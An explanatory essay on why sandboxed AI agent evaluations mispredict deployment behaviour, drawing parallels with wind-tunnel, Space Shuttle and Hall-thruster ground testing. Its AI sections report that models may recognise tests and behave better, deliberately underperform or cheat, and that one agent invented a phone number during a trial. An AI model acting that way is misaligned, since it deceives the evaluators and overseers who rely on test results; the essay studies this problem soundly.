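# When sandboxed AI evaluations fail to predict behaviour in deployment

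## What does it mean for a sandboxed test to predict deployment?

AI companies test each new model before they release it, and much of the testing takes place in closed, artificial environments. The results help them decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Those decisions depend on how the model will later behave with other people and on real computer systems, so the companies are using test results as predictions. These predictions are often inaccurate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes consistent gaps between what tests suggest AI systems can do and the real tasks for which people can rely on them. Aerospace engineers have long had a similar problem, because a wind tunnel can alter the forces it is meant to measure, which they call a facility effect.

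An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. An online shop might use an agent to read a complaint, look up the order, check the policy and refund the customer. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it instructions, tools, memory and a budget. In the shop, the scaffold passes the customer's message to the model and carries out the refund the model requests.

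A sandbox is a closed test environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting the outside world. A sandbox for a shop's agent might hold a copy of the order records, invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. Deployment is the use of a model for real work with real consequences, either by the public or inside the company that built it.

A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do, such as whether it can work out the right refund from a complaint and the shop's policy. A propensity evaluation tests what the agent tends to do when it has the opportunity, such as how often it agrees with a customer who wrongly insists that the policy promises a full refund. *The case for evaluating model behaviors*, an essay on propensity evaluations, describes the usual method. The evaluator chooses a range of situations, has a judge (often another language model with written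 criteria) score the behaviour in each, and averages the scores. The result therefore depends on the chosen situations as well as on the model.

Propensity is harder to measure than capability. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) points out that an agent that misbehaves in a test resembling role-play may only be playing the character it was given. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the less a company knows about the conditions its agent will meet, the more it has to rely on capability. Even if nobody can predict what an agent will choose to do, an evaluator can still assess how much damage it could do.

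### From a score to a release decision

Suppose the shop's evaluator runs 2,000 sandboxed conversations. An automatic grader flags 4 of them (0.2%) in which the agent told a customer that a refund had gone through when it had not. The shop's limit is 0.5%, so it releases the agent, a decision that rests on many assumptions.

One assumption is that the grader counted correctly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples of graders that miscounted, including a scoring bug in a set of software tasks that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. Another assumption is that 2,000 conversations are enough. With only four events, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.51%, so even if the sandbox were perfect, the true rate could be slightly above the shop's limit.

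The evaluator also assumes that customers will use the same system that was tested. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do and to copy its tools, filters and memory. A late change to the scaffold's instructions can make the deployed system differ from the tested one. In its checklist for judging studies of loss of control, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also recommends that evaluators try several prompts, and that these neither inflate nor suppress what a model can do.

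Other assumptions concern the world outside the sandbox. The dummy payment service has to fail about as often as the real one, and in the same ways. The invented customers have to want what real customers want, in similar proportions. The agent has to act the same way whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. These conditions must also hold after release, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that evaluations based on past data can become outdated when an agent's surroundings keep changing.

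Finally, the shop assumes that 0.5% was a sensible limit. No universal standard sets such limits. Singapore AISI suggests naming some failures as unacceptable however rare they are, and otherwise comparing the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people who do the same work. The shop's rate also counts a false claim about a £5 refund the same as one about a £5,000 refund, which should have been a deliberate choice.

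Kirgis and colleagues borrow two terms from measurement theory. A test has internal validity if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, and external validity if that ability carries over to real use. They treat safety separately because an agent can reach the right result by harmful means.

### The extrapolation gap

After a month of real use the shop runs the same grader over all 50,000 conversations and finds 300 false claims, or 0.6%. The extrapolation gap is the difference between the value a test predicts for deployment and the value found there. With *p* for the predicted rate and *r* for the realised one:

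- as a difference, *p* − *r* = 0.2% − 0.6% = −0.4 percentage points;
- as a ratio, *r* / *p* = 0.6% / 0.2% = 3.

The minus sign means the test's figure was too low. The shop can use the difference to work out the extra harm, which is 0.4% of 50,000 conversations, or 200 more false claims than it expected. The ratio measures the error relative to the forecast, which matters most for rare events, where every difference looks small.

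A forecast's error can be small in absolute terms but large in relative terms. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. The measured rate was only about 0.03 percentage points higher than the forecast, but it was about 21 times as large.

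The ratio between predicted and observed rates depends on which outcome is counted. If the shop had counted honest conversations instead of false claims, it would have predicted 99.8% and found 99.4%, a ratio of 0.996, and the same forecast would look almost perfect. A prediction of zero gives no usable ratio. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a case to each count and one to the number of trials, so that 0 in 2,000 becomes 0.5 in 2,001, or about 0.025%. They also divide the larger rate by the smaller, so a forecast three times too high gets the same score as one three times too low. This is convenient for comparing forecasting methods, but anyone deciding on a release also needs to know whether the forecast was too high or too low.

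### Where the error comes from

The error can come from the environment, from the tasks and users, or from the model's recognition of the test.

The environment includes the tools, data, time limits and safeguards that surround the agent. A sandbox artifact is a feature of that environment that changes the result and is absent in deployment. Some artifacts raise a capability score by offering a shortcut, such as a coding task's solution left in the project's stored history. Others lower the score because the sandbox lacks a tool that any real user would provide. Artifacts can also make an agent look better or worse behaved than it will be in use. Unexpected tool failures often induce misbehaviour, according to Williams and colleagues, so an agent may look better behaved in a sandbox where every tool works. It may look worse if the sandbox lacks the finished product's filters and permission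 checks.

Tasks and users in tests also differ from those in deployment for other reasons. Test designers often pick prompts that have provoked failures before, which is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but usually produces a higher failure rate than ordinary use. A narrow set of prompts can also underestimate the failure rate by leaving out the requests that cause trouble. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) observes that a task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for developers to train models on, so capability scores can overstate ability on messier work. Scores can also understate what an agent achieves in deployment, because real users may help when it gets stuck, for example by solving a CAPTCHA.

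The remaining source is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench* that it too can push a result in either direction. In a propensity test, a model may behave well because it has recognised the test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a capability test, it may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, as measured by success rates, which is the opposite of what many people would expect.

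Errors from different sources can offset one another. Suppose the shop repeats its test with the real payment service and gets 0.1% instead of 0.2%, then adds real customers' requests and gets 0.5%, and finally finds 0.6% in deployment, where the last change occurs because the model had recognised the test. The three factors are 0.5, 5 and 1.2, which multiply to the overall ratio of 3. If the real requests had only doubled the rate and recognition had made no difference, the factors would have been 0.5, 2 and 1, and the forecast would have matched deployment despite two substantial errors. Williams and colleagues report that errors from the environment and from changes in the conversations can partly cancel like this. The sources of error can never be fully separated, because an odd tool or an exam-like request may be what reveals the test to the model.

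### Which errors cost more

Suppose a test measures a dangerous capability, such as breaking into company networks. If it underestimates the capability, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs, and the resulting attacks will harm people who had no say in that decision. If it overestimates the capability, the developer may delay a useful model or add restrictions that obstruct legitimate security work. Both do real harm, but the developer can usually reverse them after further testing.

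For a safety property, the dangerous error is instead an overestimate. Suppose the test measures how reliably an agent stays within its permissions. If the figure is too high, a company may give the agent access that it will misuse, whereas a figure that is too low causes delay and unnecessary retraining. Repeated false alarms may also eventually lead a developer to dismiss a real one.

When a model underperforms on dangerous tasks and behaves unusually well in safety tests, both results therefore lead to the more serious error, which is to judge the model safer than it is. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse under test, which leads to the less serious error of judging them less safe than they are. A developer cannot correct for both errors by shifting every score by the same amount. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice with open-ended versions of tests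 and found that the gap between the two formats ran in different directions for safety and for capability, and that results from one format did not reliably predict the size of the gap.

The right quantity to predict also differs. The shop cares about its agent's average performance, but for a dangerous capability the best performance matters more, since an attacker can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. Kapoor and colleagues make this distinction when they argue that ordinary benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, are poorly suited to finding the upper limit of what agents can do. A developer with an accurate forecast of the average could still be unprepared for a determined attacker.

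### Why evaluators accept artificial conditions

Tests on live systems would avoid some of these errors, but an unreleased agent with access to those systems could leak private information or make damaging changes during the test. As Williams and colleagues note, these are the harms the test is supposed to forecast.

Cost is another obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues, who favour real-world trials as a complement to benchmarks, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, though it invented a phone number for Apple's review process. The trial cost about $1,000, so 2,000 runs, the size of the shop's test, would cost $2 million. Trials like this can show that an agent can do something, but they are a poor way to measure how often it fails.

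Live conditions also change. An agent that repeats a task on the open internet a year later may find solutions that people have since posted, so the two results are no longer comparable. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) concedes that a sandbox may omit some of what happens in deployment, but argues that a fair comparison between models requires matched conditions. It recommends using controlled and live tests together.

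A test scheduled just before public launch may come too late, because staff often begin using a new model months earlier, and by the definition above that is already deployment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists risks that arise at this stage in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025): outsiders may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and agents may pursue unintended goals on the company's own machines. METR asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Earlier testing may still miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards from what it had seen, and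 then let a limited group of staff use the model again.

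## What did ground tests get wrong about flight, and why?

Aircraft designers need to know how a new aircraft will handle before anyone flies it. They fix a small model in a wind tunnel, blow air past it and measure the forces on it. They then divide each force by the wing area and by the dynamic pressure (half the air's density times the square of its speed) to get a coefficient, a number without units. If the air flows around the model in the same pattern as around the aircraft, both have the same coefficients, and the designers can use them to calculate the forces on the full-size aircraft.

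Whether the patterns agree depends on a few ratios. The Mach number, *M* = *V*/*a*, is the speed of the air divided by the speed of sound, and it governs how much the air compresses as it moves around the aircraft. The Reynolds number compares the air's inertia with its viscosity, or internal friction:

*Re* = *ρVL*/*μ*

Here *ρ* is the air's density, *V* its speed, *L* a length such as the wing's front-to-back width, and *μ* the air's viscosity. A tunnel test should match both numbers at once, but an ordinary tunnel cannot do this for a large aircraft.

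An airliner might cruise at Mach 0.85 with a Reynolds number of 60 million. The National Academies' *Subsonic and Transonic Facilities* gives a higher Reynolds number for the Boeing 747. A one-thirtieth scale model tested at the same air speed, density and temperature has the right Mach number, but its Reynolds number is only 2 million because *L* is thirty times smaller. Blowing the air thirty times faster would restore the Reynolds number but raise the Mach number to about 25. In an unpressurised tunnel, operators can change only the speed, which changes both numbers together.

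Designers can often tolerate the mismatch because viscosity acts mostly within the boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air next to the aircraft's skin. On the model, this layer is thicker in proportion to the wing and may break away from the surface in a different place. The effect depends on the manoeuvre. Boeing measured the pitching moment, the tendency of the nose to rise or fall, on a model airliner at several Reynolds numbers. The Reynolds number made little difference up to the stall, where the wing starts to lose lift, but it changed the results beyond the stall with the flaps well extended. US certification rules require flight tests in that region too, so a designer with only low-Reynolds-number data has to guess how the aircraft will behave there.

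### Errors in both directions

*The National Transonic Facility* (Wahls, 2001) collects cases in which flight results differed from wind tunnel predictions. The C-141, a US military transport, had significantly higher wing loads in flight than tests had predicted. When an aircraft flies near the speed of sound, air accelerates over the wing to supersonic speed and then slows abruptly through a shock wave, whose position depends partly on the boundary layer beneath it. The tests predicted the wrong position for the C-141's shock wave, and the National Academies also list errors in its predicted pitching moment and tail loads.

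The larger C-5A performed better in flight than in wind-tunnel tests. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and on the C-5A this rise began at a higher speed in flight than in the tunnel, so the aircraft could cruise faster than expected. Such an error still matters, because a designer who expects worse performance may make the aircraft more conservative than necessary.

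Engineers tried drooping the DC-10 airliner's outboard ailerons, the hinged panels near the wingtips that roll the aircraft. Wind tunnel tests at a Reynolds number of about 6.5 million suggested that this would reduce drag, but flight tests found no improvement. Other aircraft had more drag than expected where their parts disturbed one another's airflow. Wahls gives the Convair 990, the F-111 and a DC-8 with experimental engine housings as examples.

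These cases don't establish how often wind tunnel tests mispredict flight, because people publish striking failures more readily than routine successes, and Wahls suspects that companies have kept further failures private. Wahls traces a number of the errors to the Reynolds number with significant confidence, but others had different causes. Wahls mentions interference from the tunnel's walls, interference from the support that holds the model, and uneven airflow.

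Engineers can raise the Reynolds number without changing the Mach number by using a bigger model, a higher pressure or a colder gas. Higher pressure increases the load on the model, whose flaps may bend or break unless the builders make them thicker, which gives them the wrong shape. Cooling avoids most of this problem because it makes the gas denser and less viscous while the load on the model stays nearly constant. NASA's National Transonic Facility, which began operating in 1984, therefore uses nitrogen at temperatures down to about −250°F (−157°C) in typical tests, and can also raise the pressure to more than eight atmospheres. Its operators control temperature, pressure and fan speed separately, so they can distinguish the effects of the Reynolds number from those of the model bending.

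This realism made testing slow. In the mid-1990s the National Academies put the facility's output at 0.36 test runs an hour, each of 25 measurements, compared with 8 runs an hour for a proposed tunnel that would reach only about a quarter of the Reynolds number. Developing a new transport or fighter aircraft took 20,000 to 25,000 hours in existing tunnels, so designers could not do all that testing in the most realistic one.

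### The Space Shuttle's first re-entry

The best-studied error of this kind came from a property of hot air that neither the Mach number nor the Reynolds number describes. In April 1981 the Space Shuttle returned from orbit for the first time, descending belly-first with its nose raised about 40 degrees. To hold that angle, it had to be in trim, meaning that the turning effects of the air on its front and rear cancelled out. The Shuttle could adjust its trim with the body flap, a hinged panel at the rear beneath the engines. Lowering the flap made the air push harder on the tail and brought the nose down.

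During the fast, high part of the descent, the Shuttle orbiter's nose tended to rise more than engineers had predicted. Engineers measure this turning effect with a coefficient, *C*ₘ, which is the pitching moment divided by the dynamic pressure, the wing area and the average width of the wing. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) gives the error in *C*ₘ as about 0.03. To cancel it, the body flap had to deflect twice as far as expected. At an altitude of 73 km and nearly Mach 24, the flap stood at 16 degrees, so the prediction would have been about 8.

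An advisory group had made the prediction by combining many hours of wind-tunnel tests into a best estimate for flight. Below Mach 15, the group scaled the results mainly by Reynolds number. Above that, it used a quantity that combines the Reynolds and Mach numbers to describe how the boundary layer affects the surrounding flow. The group also knew that air would behave differently at re-entry temperatures, but it considered the data on this too uncertain to justify changing the estimate, so it allowed for a larger error instead.

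After the flight, engineers had several possible explanations for the larger flap deflection. The air might compress differently at Mach 24 than at the lower Mach numbers of most tunnels. Viscosity might also have played a part. At high altitude the air is thin and the Reynolds number low, so a thick boundary layer might shield the flap and make it less effective, or friction around the nose might push the nose up. Or the heat might have changed the air itself. Each of these could have acted on the body of the Shuttle, on the flap, or on both. Engineers could not tell which from the flap's position alone, because a less effective flap and an unexpectedly strong nose-up force would both require a larger deflection.

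Brauckmann and colleagues tested steel models, the smallest about five inches long, in five wind tunnels at NASA's Langley Research Center. They first varied the Reynolds number in air at Mach 6, from roughly 0.8 million to 6 million. With the flap level, the pitching moment barely changed. With the flap lowered, a higher Reynolds number made it more effective because the region in front of it where air had separated from the surface shrank. The team saw this by dotting the model with oil and photographing the streaks. Going from Mach 6 to Mach 10 pushed the nose up only slightly. Viscosity therefore affected the flap, but neither viscosity nor this change in Mach number came close to explaining what happened in flight.

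The remaining possible cause was heat. A spacecraft at Mach 24 drives a strong shock wave ahead of it, which heats the air passing through enough to split oxygen and nitrogen molecules. Splitting them absorbs energy that would otherwise raise the temperature further. It also lowers the ratio of specific heats, *γ*, which describes how a gas's pressure responds to compression and expansion. For ordinary air, *γ* is 1.4. The team calculated that it fell to 1.3 just behind the shock wave and to about 1.14 near the Shuttle's underside.

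This change caused a pitching error because of the Shuttle's shape. About four-fifths of the way back, the underside starts to curve away from the oncoming air, and the flow expands to follow it. With a lower *γ*, the gas expands more and its pressure drops further. The Shuttle is also widest in this last fifth, so the lower pressure acts on a large area. The air therefore pushes up less on the tail, and the nose rises.

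To check this in a tunnel, the team replaced the air with tetrafluoromethane (CF₄), a heavy gas whose *γ* around the model is about 1.15 even without extreme heat. They compared it with air at the same Mach and Reynolds numbers, so the gas was the main difference. The heavy gas moved the pitching moment nose-up by 0.029 with the flap level and by 0.027 with the flap at 16.3 degrees, close to the error of 0.03 in flight. Measurement uncertainty was about 0.004 in the heavy gas and 0.006 in air, too small to account for the shift.

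The CF₄ tunnel ran at only Mach 6, a quarter of the Mach number in flight. Langley's helium tunnel came much closer to the flight Mach and Reynolds numbers, but its results were significantly nose-down compared with flight. Helium has a *γ* of 1.667, which is even further from the flight value than ordinary air's. So for this spacecraft at this speed, the tunnel that best matched the two standard numbers was the wrong choice.

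The computations supported the same explanation. With the flap at 16.3 degrees, going from tunnel to flight conditions shifted the pitching moment nose-up by 0.028. Lower pressure at the rear should also reduce the total force pressing against the underside, and it did, by about the right amount. An earlier study, *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994), had also attributed the discrepancy to hot-gas chemistry and computed the flap's deflection to within 10%. The researchers already knew the flight result when they ran these calculations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been. The heavy-gas experiment strengthens the case because it did not rely on the computer model.

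Some details remained unsettled. With the flap level, the computed shift was 0.040, noticeably larger than in the heavy gas. The flap was also more effective in the computer model of flight than in that of the tunnel, which is the opposite of what the weak-flap explanation requires. An analysis of the first few flights had concluded that the original prediction of the flap's effectiveness was correct. Brauckmann and colleagues called for more work on the disagreement.

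A later project by NASA and the European Space Agency used European tunnels that very briefly heat the test gas itself. *Extrapolation from Wind Tunnel to Flight*, by Muylaert, Walpot and colleagues, attributes 0.0332 of the computed shift for a level flap to hot-gas effects and 0.0045 to the higher Mach number, so hot-gas effects accounted for almost nine-tenths of it. Measurements in a French high-energy tunnel also supported the hot-gas explanation. But the computed shift was unexpectedly smaller for conditions in a higher-energy German tunnel, and the team could not fully explain why.

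### Gas and walls that are absent in space

Ground tests of a Hall thruster, an electric engine for spacecraft, have a different problem. The vacuum chamber contains gas and metal walls that the engine will not encounter in orbit. *Simulation of Hall Thruster Plume Expansion in Vacuum Chamber and Space Environments* (Lipscomb, 2025) describes how the engine works. A gas, usually xenon, flows into a ring-shaped channel. A separate part, the cathode, releases electrons, and a magnetic field traps many of them, so they circle the channel. These electrons knock other electrons off the gas atoms, leaving positively charged ions. An electric field accelerates the ions out of the open end, which pushes the engine the other way.

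The thrust is tiny. The widely used SPT-100 produces about 80 millinewtons, roughly the weight of an 8-gram object on Earth. Engineers have to test such an engine in a near vacuum, typically at about a hundred-millionth of atmospheric pressure, because it would not even start in ordinary air. But while it runs, it continually adds gas to the chamber, and in a large chamber with powerful pumps some of that gas still finds its way back. Frieman, Liu and Walker, in *Background Flow Model of Hall Thruster Neutral Ingestion*, set out the process:

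1. The thruster fires xenon ions down the chamber. Most reach the far wall, where they regain electrons and become neutral atoms again.
2. The atoms bounce back much more slowly and drift through the chamber. Pumps with surfaces cooled to about 15 degrees above absolute zero freeze some of them, but others bounce off.
3. Some of the remaining atoms enter the open end of the thruster.
4. The thruster ionises these atoms and fires them out again, as if they were fresh propellant.

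In orbit, the exhaust leaves the engine and does not return. In the chamber, some of it re-enters the engine and adds thrust, but the meter on the propellant line does not measure this recycled gas, so the engine seems more efficient than it is. The error in efficiency can be larger than the error in thrust because the efficiency calculation squares the thrust. Engineers calculate the power of the exhaust as *T*²/(2*ṁ*), where *T* is the thrust and *ṁ* the propellant flow, and divide it by the electrical power supplied. If recycled gas raised the thrust by 2% while the recorded flow and electrical power stayed the same, the calculated efficiency would rise by about 4%.

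A common way to estimate the intake treats the leftover gas as still, apart from the random motion of its atoms:

*ṁ*ᵢₙ = ¼*nmA*√(8*kT*/*πm*)

In this formula *n* is the number of atoms per unit volume, *m* the mass of one atom, *A* the area of the thruster's opening, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *T* now the temperature of the gas. For a thruster with an opening of 40 square centimetres, at room temperature and a pressure of 5 × 10⁻⁵ torr, the formula gives an intake of about 0.08 milligrams of xenon per second. That is 1.5% of a supply of 5 milligrams per second. Engineers had used this model to recommend testing all Hall thrusters below that pressure.

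Experiments on several thrusters then implied intakes 2 to 14 times larger than the model predicted. For the thruster in the example, that would be 3% to 22% of the supply. One weakness of the model is that it leaves out the current of gas that the exhaust and the pumps drive through the chamber. Earlier simulations had put the speed of this current at more than 100 metres per second. A model that Frieman and colleagues built around the current came 40% to 70% closer to the measurements. It also indicated that the intake can vary by up to 91% at the same pressure, depending on how the chamber is arranged. Two laboratories that base their safety margin on pressure alone can therefore have quite different errors.

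The effect on thrust may still be small in a particular case. *Uncertainty quantification of a multi-component Hall thruster model at varying facility pressures* (Marks, Eckels and colleagues, 2025) used data from SPT-100 thrusters on two Russian satellites. The thrust was 84.6 ± 2.4 millinewtons on the ground and 83.3 ± 3.2 in orbit. The drop is in the expected direction but smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The engines also ran at 300 volts on the ground and 310 in orbit, and nobody measured the flow of propellant in orbit, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the chamber. The paper's model predicted slightly more thrust in orbit, probably because its calibration data did not cover the change in voltage.

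The chamber's walls affect the engine electrically as well as through gas. In orbit, electrons from the cathode join the stream of positive ions and cancel its charge, which stops the spacecraft from building up a charge. In a metal chamber, ions that strike one part of the wall can take electrons from the metal, while electrons from the cathode flow into another part, and the wall carries the current between them. A significant fraction of the exhaust's charge completes the circuit through the wall, according to *Electrical Facility Effects on Hall Current Thrusters* by Walker, Langendorf and colleagues, so the engine is part of a different circuit on the ground than in orbit.

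This could affect stability, because the current through a Hall thruster constantly oscillates, and strong oscillations can impair the engine. In *Electrical Facility Effects on Hall-Effect-Thruster Cathode Coupling*, Walker, Frieman and colleagues (2016) placed two metal plates near the walls of a test chamber to represent parts of the walls, then moved the cathode from 18 to 78 centimetres away from the thruster's centre line. The oscillation frequency fell by 17% to 35% when the thruster's body was electrically connected to the chamber, and by 15% to 23% when it was not. With the cathode far out, electrons seemed to flow directly from it to the side plate. The team concluded that the walls keep the exhaust's voltage within limits that would not exist in space.

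The experiment does not show how much the oscillations would change in orbit, because moving the cathode closer to the wall also put it in a weaker magnetic field. It does show that an average can hide a change in behaviour. *Electrical Facility Effects on Hall Thruster Cathode Coupling* (Frieman, Walker and colleagues, 2016), a related study of the same type of engine, had reported no discernible change in average performance when the cathode was moved. The difference appeared only when engineers recorded the current from moment to moment.

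Larger engines make these problems worse because they release more gas and their exhaust wears more material off the chamber walls. Some of that material settles on the thruster, which makes its lifetime harder to judge. Lipscomb writes that existing chambers cannot accommodate 100-kilowatt-class engines, which NASA wants for carrying heavy cargo to Mars.

### Precise tests with wrong answers

A missing condition is harder to discover from inside a test than an added one. Engineers can let extra xenon into a vacuum chamber, measure how the thrust changes, and use the trend to estimate the thrust at zero pressure. In the Shuttle's cold-air tunnel tests, no change in speed or pressure could make the air hot enough to reveal the problem. Engineers needed a different gas, a different kind of tunnel or a computer model, and they had to suspect heat before they could choose one. Many facilities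 have both faults. An ordinary wind tunnel does not match the Reynolds number of flight, and its walls and model support disturb the flow.

Repeating tests carefully does not reveal either fault if every test shares it. By the time of the 1995 Shuttle study, Langley had improved the instruments in its wind tunnels and made the airflow more even in most of them. The study's new tests in air still broadly agreed with the preflight predictions, and at Mach 10 they were further from the flight result than those predictions were. Under the best conditions, the Mach 10 tunnel could measure the pitching moment to within 0.0023, about a thirteenth of the error on the first re-entry. The calculation behind that figure covered the force sensors, the angle of the model and variations in the airflow, but not the possibility that cold air was the wrong gas.

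More measurements reduce random error but not constant error. If a tunnel's readings scatter by 0.005 around a value that is wrong by 0.03, averaging 100 independent readings cuts the random error to 0.0005 but leaves the 0.03 error unchanged. Similarly, more sandboxed conversations would narrow the online shop's confidence interval without making its dummy payment service more realistic.

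## How did engineers bound the difference between ground test and flight?

The Space Shuttle's engineers made two estimates of how wrong their predictions might be, one from disagreements between ground tests and one from the record of earlier aircraft. They needed the second because repeating wind tunnel tests could not reveal an error that every tunnel shared. Good estimates were important because the Shuttle would carry a crew on its first trip to orbit.

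### Tolerances and variations

Engineers based the smaller estimate on wind tunnel tests. Over 27,000 hours, they had tested different models of the Shuttle in different tunnels, and the results did not quite agree. They called these disagreements tolerances and treated them as the smallest error to expect in flight (Cobleigh, 1998, *Development of the X-33 Aerodynamic Uncertainty Model*).

Engineers called the larger estimate the variations. Gamble, Cooke and colleagues describe in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties* how a team from NASA, the US Air Force and the Shuttle's contractors compared predictions with flight measurements for earlier aircraft of similar shape, including the X-15 rocket plane and the XB-70 bomber. The team plotted the differences against Mach number and drew smooth limits to represent a near-worst case. Choosing the aircraft and drawing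 the limits both required judgement, so the members had to reach a consensus. They also had little data, because few earlier flight programmes had set out to check predictions.

Variations are larger than tolerances because they include errors that all the tunnels share. Suppose three tunnels measure a coefficient as 0.099, 0.100 and 0.101, and the aircraft's value in flight is 0.110. The measurements differ from their average by at most 0.001, but a prediction based on that average is wrong by 0.010. Engineers can find the larger error only by comparing the prediction with flight data, and the comparison helps with the next aircraft only if that aircraft's error is of a similar size.

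Engineers used both estimates to test the flight control system, the software that moves the Shuttle's control surfaces and fires its small steering thrusters. They simulated re-entry as follows:

1. They ran the simulation with the predicted aerodynamics and then with the variations. If the system coped with both, they approved it.
2. If it failed with the variations, they tried again with the tolerances. Failure at this stage meant that they had to change the design.
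3. If it passed with the tolerances but had failed with the variations, specialists reviewed whether the failing case was realistic. A management board then either accepted the risk or required a design change.

The engineers could not test every combination of errors. The Shuttle's rolling and sideways motion alone depended on nine main coefficients, and if each could be too high or too low, there were 512 combinations at every flight condition. They picked 26 that looked dangerous, flew almost 600 piloted simulations with them, and used 7 for most of the formal checks. For those checks they also stopped assuming that related errors would all be at their worst together. They used wind tunnel data to estimate how pairs of errors were related, and chose cases on the edge of an ellipse meant to contain 99% of the likely combinations.

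In some simulations, the Shuttle's response to the ailerons reversed near Mach 5, so engineers redesigned the control system to start turns with the thrusters instead. One problem remained when certain errors coincided with very strong winds, also near Mach 5. Managers accepted it after engineers showed that the winds expected in April, when the first flight was due, were less severe than those in the simulation.

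Larger allowances also reduced what the Shuttle could carry. *The Space Shuttle Launch Vehicle Aerodynamic Verification Challenges* (Wallace, Austin and colleagues) reports that engineers switched from tolerances to variations for the climb to orbit in the late 1970s. To protect the structure against the larger errors, they planned for the Shuttle to climb with its nose one degree further below the oncoming airflow, which reduced the payload by about 800 pounds (360 kg).

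### Errors outside the allowance

Before the first flight, engineers had dealt with the effects of hot air by enlarging the allowance for error instead of changing the prediction. The allowance was still too small, and Gamble and colleagues list the total pitching moment on the first re-entry as falling outside it. Cobleigh later found that the Shuttle's error limits fitted its pitching-moment errors well only up to the speeds at which hot-air effects began.

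Engineers could hardly have anticipated this error from the record of earlier aircraft. The fastest, the X-15, never reached Mach 7, whereas the Shuttle re-entered at about Mach 25.

The Shuttle nevertheless had enough control to fly safely. Its body flap went down to about 16 degrees, almost exactly the lower limit of 16.3 degrees in the preflight trim calculations. The engineers had also used the pitching-moment variations to decide where to put the centre of gravity. They placed it about 10 inches ahead of the rearmost position in the design, which helped to bring the nose down. The allowance was too small, but it had led them to leave some room for an error in this direction.

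The climb to orbit also produced errors larger than the variations. The Shuttle flew a steeper path than expected and dropped its solid rocket boosters about 10,000 feet (3,000 metres) too high. Engineers at first doubted the flight measurements because they had thought the variations were conservative. They accepted them after reconstructing the flight path and seeing similar results on the next two flights. Wallace and colleagues trace part of the error to wind tunnel tests that simulated the rocket exhaust without including an effect of its temperature. They assumed the rest came from the Reynolds number.

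For most other coefficients, Gamble and colleagues found that the actual errors were comparable to the variations at some point during re-entry, so the variations had not been too large.

### Borrowing errors from other aircraft

In the 1990s NASA was developing the X-33, an uncrewed vehicle to test technology for single-stage rockets that could reach orbit. It was a lifting body, an aircraft whose fuselage provides much of its lift. It had no pilot to compensate for surprises, so its control system had to cope with any reasonable error in the predictions of how it would fly.

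Cobleigh estimated those errors from the records of six earlier lifting bodies and the Shuttle. For each lifting-body coefficient, Cobleigh drew a smooth curve through the flight measurements and subtracted the prediction, usually at every 4 degrees of angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air). Cobleigh then plotted the differences against Mach number and judged the largest error to expect. The lifting-body data stopped at Mach 1.6, so the limits for higher speeds were based on the Shuttle alone.

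One coefficient measures how strongly the rudder turns the nose left or right. The Shuttle's limits for this coefficient were also wide enough to cover the errors found on the lifting bodies, so Cobleigh adopted them for the X-33 and added 20%, because the X-33 would have less wind tunnel testing. At Mach 5 the X-33 limit was 61.8% of the predicted value, which implies a Shuttle limit of 51.5%. If the prediction were 0.0010 per degree of rudder, the control system would have to handle any value from about 0.0004 to 0.0016. At Mach 30 the limit reached 120%, which allows for the rudder turning the nose the wrong way.

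The limit grows with speed because a re-entering vehicle flies with its nose high, so its body shields the rudder from the air. During the climb, the X-33 would meet the air at a smaller angle. Above Mach 3, Cobleigh recommended a limit of only 30% for angles below 10 degrees.

To test the control system, engineers planned to simulate the same mission many times with randomly chosen errors. Cobleigh treated each limit as three standard deviations of a normal distribution, so a random draw of 1.5 standard deviations would give a rudder error of 30.9% at Mach 5. In a normal distribution, 99.7% of errors would stay within the limit. That figure is an assumption, because the records of seven vehicles are far too few to establish it.

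Engineers also had to choose whether to transfer an error from one vehicle to another as a difference or a ratio, the same choice that arose for the online shop's forecast. Cobleigh first used absolute differences for errors in damping, the air's resistance to rotation. Some of the resulting cases made the X-33 unstable, which seemed too pessimistic. Cobleigh then used percentages, and found that the lifting bodies had generally kept at least half of their predicted damping. Whether the simulated X-33 was stable therefore depended on whether the errors were transferred as differences or percentages.

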